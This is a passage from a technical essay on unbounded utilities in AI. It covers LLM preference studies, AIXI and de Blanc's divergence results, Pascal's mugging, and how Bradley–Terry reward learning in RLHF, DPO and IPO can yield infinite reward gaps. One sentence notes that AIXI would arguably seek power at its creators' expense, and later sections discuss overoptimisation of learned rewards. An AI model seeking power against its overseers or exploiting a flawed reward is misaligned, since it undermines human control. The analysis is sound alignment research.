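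Indifference alone would not produce a hierarchy in forced choices. If a model picks at random when it is indifferent, or always picks "A", then asking in both orders gives each option half of the choices, and the fitted utilities are equal. Something must therefore tilt GPT-4o's answers towards some countries. But a tilt that disappears when the model can answer "neutral" is weak evidence that it would sacrifice ten lives for one.

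The reply also doesn't cover models that have no definite preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences. The models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and some mostly chose "depends". Someone who thinks the better option depends on unstated details is not indifferent, and slightly improving one option may not change their answer. Such preferences violate Completeness, so no single utility function represents them. A forced choice hides the missing preference by requiring a ranking, much as the nonstandard values of Schervish and colleagues fill in comparisons that the experts left open.

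A model's preferences can also change with its deployment context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found such shifts in a model's ranking of countries. To test whether utilities shift too, the paper fits a separate Thurstonian model for each context, using 50 outcomes and setting the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. Otherwise each context would have its own zero, and one couldn't compare utilities between contexts.

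Prices allow a stricter test. If a language model estimates that a customer would pay $900 for one laptop and $700 for another, it should also estimate that the customer would need $200 in compensation to accept the second instead of the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this kind of test to numerical judgements that language models make from descriptions of people's preferences. It finds that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce their average judgements. This matters for elicitation because some systems now feed such judgements directly into optimisation. If the estimates are inconsistent for ordinary purchases, there is little reason to trust them about outcomes a million times more valuable.

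*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports the original pattern. It repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, covering religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. However, the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. A utility function can therefore predict a model's answers to a questionnaire very well without being the objective the model pursues when it acts.

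## Can an agent that considers every computable world have an unbounded objective?

An agent can keep unbounded utilities by ranking only gambles with finite expected utility, but this helps only if its own options have finite expected utility too, which depends on its beliefs. If the agent gives some probability to every world a computer program could simulate, and its utilities are unbounded, then under fairly weak conditions none of its policies has a finite expected utility.

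### AIXI and the universal prior

A prior gives the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, which covers every hypothesis that a program can express and favours simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, and the hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−K). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than another is about a million times less probable.

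Marcus Hutter used this prior in 2000 to define AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learning agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment, meaning every computable rule for producing percepts in response to actions. It updates its probabilities as percepts arrive and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although others may earn more in a particular environment. AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it, but theorists use it to study what an agent would do if computing power were no obstacle.

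The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards are not too close to zero. The problem with unbounded utilities, however, arises under all of these priors. It doesn't affect AIXI in its usual form, where rewards are capped and discounted, but it appears once a designer replaces those rewards with an uncapped objective.

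### Utilities that grow faster than probabilities shrink

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for a simple kind of agent. The environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent enters a number, gets a number back, and assigns a utility to what it gets. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. The expected utility of k is the sum, over all hypotheses f, of the probability of f times the utility of f(k). The proof needs two conditions:

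- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, and some computable formula gives a positive lower limit on each of these probabilities.
- The size of the utilities, ignoring their sign, is always at least as great as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Universal priors meet the condition on probabilities even though they are not computable. The shortest program for a hypothesis can't be longer than one we already have, so the known program's length gives a lower bound on the hypothesis's probability.

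The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which are the largest outputs of programs of a given size that halt. With all programs in a numbered list, let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on input k, ignoring programs that never halt.

1. No computable function stays above B. Suppose that F did. We could then write a program that looks up its own number in the list, m, and outputs F(m). (A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to their own numbers in this way.) This program is one of the first m, so B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts the assumption. A computable function can't stay above B even from some point onwards, because adding a constant would then put it above B everywhere.
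2. We can turn each program in the list into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis returns the recorded results for inputs that the agent has tried. For any other input, it runs the program on k and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large as the program's result. If the program finishes, the search succeeds, because utilities have no cap.
3. The conversion in step 2 is mechanical, so we can compute a lower limit on the probability of each new hypothesis. Let 1/q(j) be the smallest of these limits for the first j programs. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many values of j. For each of them, take the program that produced B(j). The matching hypothesis has a utility of at least B(j) and a probability of at least 1/q(j), so it contributes at least 1 to the expected utility.

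Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, so the sum can't converge. The sum always converges when utilities are bounded. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gives the dollar version of the St. Petersburg game a finite value, but it doesn't solve the problem here. The logarithm is computable and unbounded, so de Blanc's theorem applies to it, as it does to every slower-growing computable function without an upper limit, such as the logarithm of the logarithm. The logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to the preferences of language models would also make expected utility diverge if an agent used them for every quantity. More evidence doesn't help, because some hypotheses will fit any finite set of observations perfectly and predict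 something enormous next.

### From single inputs to whole policies

In this simple setting, the agent can compare inputs it has already tried because it knows what they return. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the setting to an agent that acts repeatedly. Each percept can depend on all the actions so far, so an action that was harmless before could have any effect when repeated, and the agent can no longer compare actions by their past results. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts.

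As in the first paper, the utility function doesn't have to be computable. A program only has to be able to inspect the beginnings of some sequences and certify arbitrarily large lower bounds on utility that hold whatever follows. Every policy's expected utility is then either undefined or +∞. If a program can instead certify arbitrarily large losses, expected utility is undefined or −∞. If programs can certify both, it is undefined.

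The environments in this proof produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, so an agent that compared policies by their expected difference, as Colyvan proposed, could ignore them. But a small change to the proof makes each environment produce its high-utility sequence only if the agent's next action is a, and a fixed low-utility sequence otherwise. Infinitely many of these environments then each contribute at least 1 to the expected advantage of a over another action b. Swapping a and b gives infinitely many environments that each contribute at least 1 in favour of b, so the expected difference is also undefined.

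De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to bound the utility function. Another is to consider fewer environments, as any real system would have to. If an agent considers only programs up to some length, each with a finite utility, every expectation is finite. However, the largest utilities those programs can produce may dominate the total. Allowing slightly longer programs can introduce far larger utilities that favour a different action, so the agent's choices would depend on the length limit its programmers chose.

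A designer could also use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a percept sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, which has no cap, and states that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This works for the prior that de Blanc uses as an illustration, under which program number i has a probability proportional to 2^(−i). It doesn't work for AIXI's weights of 2^(−K). Consider the sequences that spell out an m-digit binary number and then repeat one symbol forever. Ignoring constant factors, there are 2^m of them, and most have a complexity of at least m. Each has a weight of at least 2^(−m)/m², because a program can list the m digits and needs only about 2 log₂ m further bits to specify m. Together they contribute at least

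2^m × m × 2^(−m)/m² = 1/m,

and the sum of 1/m over all m is infinite.

The last way to avoid the theorem is to let utility depend on the world instead of the agent's percepts. De Blanc considers the restriction to percepts perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, since it is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Without this restriction, the theorem no longer applies, and whether expected utilities are finite depends on the utility function. But the happy-life planner, which cares about lives and not reports of lives, gains little from this, because short programs can also describe worlds with enormous populations.

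### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, turned this last point into a story in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, yet a short program can compute it.

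The universal prior does penalise the stranger's story, because a world run by such a being would take many bits to specify. In a 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calculates how complex the story must be for this penalty to offset the promised lives. If the stranger mentions 10^100 lives, a complexity above 332 bits is enough to make the offer nearly worthless, since 2^(−332) is about 10^(−100). To offset 10^(10^100) lives, the story would need a complexity of more than 10^100 bits, which is implausible for something one can explain in a minute. This problem doesn't arise for smaller offers, such as the 10^18 happy days in Nick Bostrom's version of the mugging, which Yudkowsky is content to give a probability below 10^(−18).

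If the stranger's words make the threatened outcome even slightly more likely than its opposite, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives outweighs everything else the agent cares about. A common reply is that the stranger might just as well do the opposite of what he threatens, but this works only if the two possibilities cancel almost perfectly.

Most people would dismiss the mugger. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system that calculated with something like the universal prior would have no separate way to recognize that the result was absurd, and would act on it. The problem arises even without a mugger, because the agent's hypotheses already include such worlds. The prior works well for predictions because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1, so the weighted sum of predictions always converges. If utilities are unbounded, their weighted sum need not converge.

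### Penalising claims of great influence

Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. De Blanc's theorem would not apply if the penalty were strong enough, because no general method can tell how long a program will run, and so no formula could give a lower limit on the probabilities. But the penalty would distort the agent's beliefs about ordinary things. A universe in which the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop takes much less computation than one with real galaxies, so the agent would have to consider it more likely.

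The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty on influence instead, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Few people can decide the fate of N others. Suppose that at most ten people can share responsibility for a decision, and at most ten such decisions can settle any one person's fate. An agent picked at random from everyone who exists then has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fate of N people. This chance shrinks as fast as the stakes grow, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

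The penalty is mild at the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 10^11 humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10^(−68). It takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome that prior, and a person's eyes deliver far more than that every second.

The penalty becomes absurd at the scale of the mugging. Suppose the stranger promises to save 10^(10^100) lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers. An agent that initially gave his claim one chance in 10^(10^100) of being true would need over 10^100 bits of evidence to believe him, more than a lifetime of experience could supply. The agent would also have to reject good science. If a physicist found simple equations that explained dark energy perfectly and implied that our descendants could create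 10^(10^100) people, the agent would have to conclude that the equations were wrong.

Yudkowsky later noticed that such an agent might still behave sensibly. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the probability of his claim rises from 1/N to about a billion over N. With N lives at stake, paying him saves about a billion lives in expectation, so the agent pays. Its response is proportional to the evidence and doesn't depend on N. Yudkowsky is still uneasy about an agent that hands over money while almost certain that doing so will achieve nothing.

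The leverage penalty is also not enough by itself. If saving N lives has a probability of 1/N for every N, each possibility contributes one life to the expectation and the sum is infinite. With the complexity penalty added, a hypothesis about N lives contributes 2^(−K) × 1/N × N = 2^(−K), and these contributions have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the combined prior because N can be as large as a Busy Beaver number, and 1/N then falls below every computable lower limit.

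The penalty solves the mathematical problem, but only for utilities that count people. If utility grows without limit with something else, such as the length of a single life, the designer has to treat each stretch of that life as a separate person. The penalty also changes the agent's beliefs about physics to make a sum converge, which is a strange reason to change them. Yudkowsky had found no better candidate but described the problem as wide open.

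### AIXI with other utility functions

More recently, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI maximise a user-specified utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and percepts. They do this partly because AIXI in its usual form would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose.

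They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of any infinite history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Discounted rewards satisfy this requirement. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 rewards adds at most 0.0043 to the return. This condition on histories is unrelated to the Archimedean axiom, which is also called continuity.

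If the utility function isn't continuous, there may be no optimal policy. For example, an agent can press a button once, and it receives 1 − 1/t, without discounting, if it presses at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing at step 10 yields 0.9 and pressing at step 100 yields 0.99, so it is always better to press one step later. But an agent that always waits gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. The utility function isn't continuous because an agent that has waited for a million steps may still end up with almost 1 or with 0.

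This example has no best policy even though all its utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a cap doesn't guarantee that one exists. But the failure is much milder than the one de Blanc found. Every policy has a well-defined value, and a designer satisfied with 99% of the upper limit can have the agent press the button at step 100.

### Why continuity implies a cap

Wyeth and Hutter want to allow as many utility functions as possible, but their conditions exclude every unbounded one. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step. Suppose a continuous utility function had no upper limit.

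1. There are finitely many possible first steps, each consisting of an action and a percept. At least one of them must have continuations with arbitrarily high utility. If each first step had its own limit, the largest of these would be a limit for all histories.
2. Choose such a first step. By the same reasoning, at least one second step after it has continuations with arbitrarily high utility, and so on without end.
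3. These choices produce an infinite history h. However much of h has passed, the utility could still turn out to be arbitrarily high. But h has some finite utility, and by continuity a long enough beginning of h must determine it to within, say, 1. This is a contradiction.

The same argument gives a lower limit, and it still works if some histories end after finitely many steps. In topological terms, the histories form a compact space, and every continuous function on a compact space is bounded.

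Suppose the happy-life planner's percept at each step reports either one more happy life or the end of the count, and a history that reports n lives has utility n. After a million reports, the total could still be any number above a million. The utility function is therefore discontinuous at the history in which the count never ends, whatever finite utility we give that history.

De Blanc's second paper allows infinitely many possible percepts, so a single percept could report a population of any size. A utility function that depends only on the first percept is then continuous and can be unbounded. With finitely many percepts, de Blanc's definition of a computable utility function implies that the function is continuous and therefore bounded. But the theorem still applies to the planner's utility function, because a program can certify a utility of n as soon as the count ends at n. If the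 endless count gets utility 0, for example, every policy has an expected utility that is undefined or infinite.

### When hypotheses stop predicting

Some programs in AIXI's mixture of hypotheses stop producing percepts, or run forever without producing the next one, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of the possible next percepts therefore add up to less than 1. To calculate an expected utility, we have to decide what the missing probability means.

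Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that there are strong arguments for this interpretation, and suggest that the missing probability can equally represent ignorance about what comes next. They evaluate each policy by its lowest expected utility over all ways of distributing the missing probability among continuations.

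The two interpretations can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3 if we interpret the end of the percepts as death. If we interpret it as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives the smallest possible reward, 1, at every step. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so action 2 becomes the better choice. The table also shows what happens if we subtract 3 from every reward.

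| Meaning of missing probability | Rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the death interpretation, subtracting 3 reverses the agent's preference, because death always counts as 0 and is now better than staying alive. Martin and colleagues found that AIXI's behaviour can change radically in this way. In ordinary expected utility theory, the zero point is arbitrary. It is also arbitrary under the ignorance interpretation, which fills in the missing probability, so subtracting 3 lowers every policy's value by 3.

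Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that it does not justify assuming the worst. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth describes it as early work without complete proofs and does not expect it to be easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful.

Assuming the worst also requires a lower limit on utility. Without one, any missing probability could lead to arbitrarily bad continuations, and every policy would be worth −∞. An upper limit is still needed too, because the hypotheses in de Blanc's proofs never stop predicting. They have no missing probability to be pessimistic about, so their contributions to the sum stay as large as before.

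## What goes wrong when an unbounded reward is learned from comparisons?

AIXI and its variants maximise a reward or utility function that someone has already written down. Developers of language models rarely have one, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they instead show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that predicts the votes. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The usual statistical model of the votes puts no limit on the rewards, and fitting it to even a small dataset can push them to infinity.

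### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength, and assume that the odds of a person choosing A over B equal A's strength divided by B's. If A is three times as strong as B, for example, A gets three votes out of four. Now define an answer's reward r as the natural logarithm of its strength. The logarithm of the odds is then the difference in rewards, d = r(A) − r(B), and solving for the probability gives

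P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logistic function of d. It equals 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1, and 88% when d is 2. Chess ratings use the same idea. So does the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' answers, although it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

Only differences in reward affect the predictions, so we can add 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt without changing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't show whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

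Suppose that n people compare A with B and k of them choose A. The votes are most probable when the formula gives A a k/n chance of being chosen, so the best estimate of the difference is d = ln(k/(n − k)). If one person out of 100 chooses B, the estimate is ln 99, or about 4.6. If all 100 choose A, the estimate would be ln(100/0), which is undefined. No finite estimate is best in that case, because a larger d always makes the unanimous vote more probable. Its probability is 37% when d is 4.6, 99.5% when d is 10 and 99.99998% when d is 20.

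The rewards of whole groups of answers can also diverge. Suppose every vote between an answer in one group and an answer in another went to the first group. Raising all the rewards in the first group by the same amount doesn't change the predictions within either group, and it improves the prediction for every vote between them. The best fit again puts an infinite gap between the groups.

Comparisons with an intermediate answer can keep the estimated gap between two answers finite. If A beats C by 100 votes to 0, but A beats B by 90 to 10 and B beats C by 90 to 10, the best estimate of the gap between A and C is about 4.6. This resembles measuring a large utility in stages, and it relies on the model combining the stages correctly.

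As with the Thurstonian model, large finite differences in reward are practically indistinguishable from one another. People choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons when the difference is 10, and once in 485 million when it is 20. The chance that they never choose the worse answer in 1,000 comparisons is 96% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

### What the size of a reward measures

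The standard gamble measures a utility by the risks a person would take for it, whereas the Bradley–Terry model infers differences in reward from how consistently people choose one option over another. Everyone prefers $20 to $10, so a reward model fitted to that comparison would put an infinite gap between them, although nobody thinks $20 is infinitely better. An infinite difference in learned reward is therefore no evidence that anyone has infinite utilities like those of Lehmann's patient.

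The opposite error is possible too, because people may vote almost at random when an important difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a vote as

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that a careful judge would find, β is the attention that this comparison receives, and η is a bias, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. Suppose there is no bias. If Δ is 0.1 and β is 1, the better answer gets 52.5% of the votes. It gets the same share if Δ is 10 and β is 0.01. More votes would determine the product of Δ and β more precisely but would never separate them.

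Together, these errors can reverse a designer's priorities. If raters notice every spelling mistake but almost never notice a wrong drug dose, the fitted reward will give spelling far more weight than the dose.

Uneven attention can even produce the wrong ranking when every majority is right. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and 100 people vote on each pair:

- A beats B by 52 to 48.
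- A beats C by 55 to 45.
- B beats C by 80 to 20.

When each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. B has 128 and A has 107, so B ranks first. Xing proves that no set of rewards can reproduce log odds like these, because A's lead over C would have to equal the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and it doesn't. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, Xing found more inconsistency of this kind than chance would explain.

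Other evidence, such as response times, might help separate Δ from β. Xing found that response times in a dataset of perceptual comparisons carried information about the size of a difference that votes did not. But those judgements were about what people saw, and a rater who overlooks a wrong dose may respond as quickly as one comparing answers that contain no errors.

### Infinite differences and the KL penalty

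Developers don't let the language model maximise the learned reward freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is the probability the model gave to each answer before this training. The objective is

expected reward − t × KL(new policy, starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved and t sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

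starting probability × exp(reward/t).

To see why, call this policy π* and divide the objective by t. The result equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the new policy and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* maximizes the objective.

The odds of A against B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by exp(d/t). Suppose both answers start with equal probability and A wins 99 votes out of 100, so d is 4.6. The trained model then produces A 99% of the time with t = 1, 61% with t = 10, and 51% with t = 100. If A wins every vote, d is infinite and the model always produces A, whatever t is.

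Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The penalty fails because it is finite even when an answer is removed entirely. If the losing answer starts with a probability of 1/2, the penalty for dropping it is t × ln 2, or about 0.69t. An infinite gain in reward outweighs this however large t is.

The votes on a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, the first three voters have a 51% chance of all choosing A, and the first five have a 33% chance. If only one person votes on each pair, every result is unanimous.

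The problem appears most directly in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that skips the reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy so that r(A) − r(B) equals t times the change in the log odds of A against B since training began. It then puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model directly on the votes. If every vote favours A over B, the fit keeps improving as the odds of A against B grow. Azar and colleagues tested DPO with three possible answers and one vote on each pair, where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They ran it ten times at each penalty strength, for 18,000 training steps, and every run moved towards giving all of the probability to a.

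Conversely, DPO pushes the probability of an answer that loses its only comparison towards zero. Azar and colleagues expect this to be much more common in real data, because a language model has a vast number of possible answers and the dataset includes few of them more than once.

They suggest that standard RLHF may avoid the worst of this because developers never fit the reward model perfectly. Developers regularise it, by penalising extreme parameters, and stop training after a while. But the size of the reward then depends partly on how long training lasted. If we fit a single unanimous comparison by gradient descent with a step size of 1, the estimated difference in reward after n steps is roughly ln n, which is about 7 after a thousand steps and 14 after a million. The votes give no reason to prefer either estimate, yet with t = 1 the losing answer is about a thousand times less likely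 under the second.

### A capped score instead of a reward

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log odds, which have no limit. Raising an answer's share of the votes from 50% to 73% adds 1 to its log odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. They propose a family of objectives that replaces the log odds with any non-decreasing function of an answer's chance of winning. If we use the chance itself, an answer's score is the probability that people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, which is always between 0 and 1.

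They call this method identity preference optimisation (IPO). For each vote, let h be the change in the log odds of the winner against the loser since the start of training. DPO's loss always falls as h grows. IPO's loss is proportional to

(h − 1/(2t))²,

so it rises again once h passes 1/(2t). Suppose there are two answers with equal starting probabilities, and everyone prefers the first. IPO gives the first answer a probability of 99.3% when t = 0.1, 62% when t = 1 and 51% when t = 10. A developer can therefore use t to keep the model close to its starting point even when the votes are unanimous.

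IPO can't represent how much better one answer is than another. Suppose everyone prefers a to b and b to c. If each answer is compared with an alternative that is equally likely to be any of the three, and ties count as half a win, the scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. They would be the same if a and b were nearly equal and c were a catastrophe. If all three start with equal probability and t is 1, the trained model still produces c 23% of the time. Reducing t to 0.1 lowers this to about 0.1%, but it also makes the model choose a over b almost every time, even if the difference between them is trivial. This is a familiar drawback of capped utilities, but here the scores depend on ranks and ignore magnitudes.

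Azar and colleagues support IPO with examples that have only a handful of possible answers, and leave tests on language models to future work. Their diagnosis has held up. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, presents IPO as a way to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption, and reports that a version which collects votes during training is equivalent to an existing method based on game theory. In March 2026, Paper Digest, a website that ranks papers by influence, placed the IPO paper first among those from its conference.

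Later work has also replaced the KL divergence in the penalty with a chi-squared divergence, which grows faster as the new policy moves away from the old one. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this makes training provably robust to overoptimisation, which standard DPO is not. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) develops this approach and still assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The change would not solve the problem of unanimous votes by itself, because the penalty for dropping an answer is still finite and the fitted difference in reward is still infinite.

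### How many votes a large difference requires

Theorists usually assume that rewards are bounded when they prove guarantees for RLHF. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) assumes that every true reward lies between −R_max/2 and R_max/2, so the rewards of any two answers differ by at most R_max. This excludes infinite differences, but a large R_max can still make a guarantee useless.

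The reason is that the logistic curve is nearly flat when the difference is large. At a difference of d, its slope is roughly e^(−d), so a small error in the estimated probability becomes an error about e^d times as large in the estimated reward difference. The table shows roughly how many votes on a pair are needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

| True difference in reward | Chance that a voter picks the worse answer | Votes needed |
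|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 20 |
| 4.6 | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 88,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1.9 billion |

When the difference in reward is large, each additional unit in the difference multiplies the number of votes needed by about 2.7. Large differences are common in practice, for example when a question has one correct answer and nearly everyone prefers it. Earlier guarantees for RLHF with votes collected during training relied on converting errors in probability into errors in reward, so the number of votes they required grew exponentially with R_max. Some researchers had conjectured that this growth might be unavoidable.

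Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm can avoid it by choosing its comparisons well. Many methods compare each new answer with one from the starting model. Once the model has improved, good and excellent answers both win almost every time, so the votes don't show which is better. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, compares new answers with those of a fixed earlier version of the model, and periodically replaces that version with a better one. It also explores answers that might win more votes, whereas earlier methods explored answers that might have a high reward.

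The proof relies on a lemma that applies when the current answer is at most 1 unit better than the comparison answer. In that case, the current answer's reward falls short of the best answer's by at most 20 × R_max times the gap between their chances of beating the comparison answer. The factor is linear in R_max rather than exponential because the current answer still loses often enough for a better answer to win noticeably more often. The number of votes required therefore grows only polynomially with R_max. Chen and colleagues also report that SE-POPO outperformed the methods they compared it with on public benchmarks.

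This is real progress, but only for finding good answers. SE-POPO can identify the better of two answers without learning whether their rewards differ by 10 or 20, and its guarantee still requires a finite R_max. A designer who wanted to use the learned reward to choose between a safe option and a gamble would also need to know the size of the differences. The table still applies to any pair whose difference has to be estimated directly.

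Other recent guarantees also include limits on the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that sees only part of what affects a person's preferences, such as the text a user types but not what the user believes. They constrain the parameters of the Bradley–Terry reward, then divide the error of the estimate into three parts. Collecting more votes removes only the part that comes from having finitely many of them. The other two come from the learner's faulty model of what it can't see and from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

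### A vehicle that never arrives

A learned reward can also produce an infinite return even when every individual reward is finite. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 for each move on an ordinary road. Coins add a little to its score, and roadblocks subtract a little. The journey ends when the vehicle reaches its destination, which earns 50, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. There is no discounting and no limit on the length of a journey.

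The researchers knew this reward function, but their algorithms had to infer it from people's choices. They report that a policy based on a poorly learned reward can avoid every stopping point forever, which makes its true return minus infinity.

The votes can easily lead to such a reward. The most common model assumes that people compare the total reward of two routes. If both routes have three moves, adding 2 to the reward for every move adds 6 to both totals and changes no prediction, so the votes fit a reward of +1 per move as well as −1. With the true reward, a vehicle that arrives on its tenth move earns 41. With the altered reward, it earns 61, but it could earn an unlimited amount by driving around forever. The ambiguity is harmless when comparing three-move routes, but it reverses the best policy when the vehicle can choose how long to drive.

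Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept returns finite by using a discount factor of 0.999, which barely affects good policies. The endless journey then has a true return of about −1,000, twenty times as bad as hitting a sheep immediately. But the vehicle still never arrives, because under the altered reward driving forever is worth 1,000 and arriving is worth about 60.

A better remedy is to include comparisons between routes of different lengths. If one route reaches the destination after one move and the other continues for three, adding 2 to the reward for each move raises their totals by 2 and 6, so the votes can help rule out that change. When the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons in which one route arrived early, the learned rewards produced near-optimal driving more often.

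People may not be comparing total rewards. In one experiment, participants who had no instructions on how to choose gave only 53.7% of their votes to the route with the higher total. A model based on regret, which measures how far each route falls short of the best possible driving, matched 68.8% of the votes. The regret model also avoids the same ambiguity about reward per move.

### Learning from what people do

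An AI system can infer what someone wants by watching them act instead of asking for votes, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem called partial identifiability. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this problem by Joar Skalse and others, and adds the difficulty that people are often still finding out what they like. For example, someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers.

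They consider a person who receives rewards and a predictor that sees only the person's actions. The person's regret is the reward from always taking the best action, minus the reward the person actually received. A no-regret learner is someone whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Predicting what a no-regret learner should do is easy. The predictor can guess that the learner's last action was the best one, and its total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's regret. The extra 1 covers the first guess, before the predictor has seen anything, and assumes that no action is more than 1 worse than the best. If rewards were unbounded, the loss from that first guess could be arbitrarily large.

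In general, it is impossible to learn how much the person values their other options. Suppose someone watches only thrillers, which have a reward of 1. They have no regret whether comedies have a reward of 0.9 or 0. Their actions are the same in both cases, so in one of them the predictor's estimate for comedies must be wrong by at least 0.45 on average, however many actions it is given. If rewards are unbounded, the reward for comedies could also be any negative number, so the error has no limit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the most one can hope to learn from a no-regret learner is the best action.

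The result is better for a learner who keeps making mistakes in a predictable way. If the learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), for a known β, the frequencies of their choices eventually reveal the differences between rewards. This extends the Bradley–Terry assumption to more than two options, and it again depends on people sometimes choosing the worse option. If nobody ever chooses an option by mistake, the data can't show whether it is infinitely bad or just bad enough never to have been chosen.

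### Assumptions that a learned reward no longer guarantees

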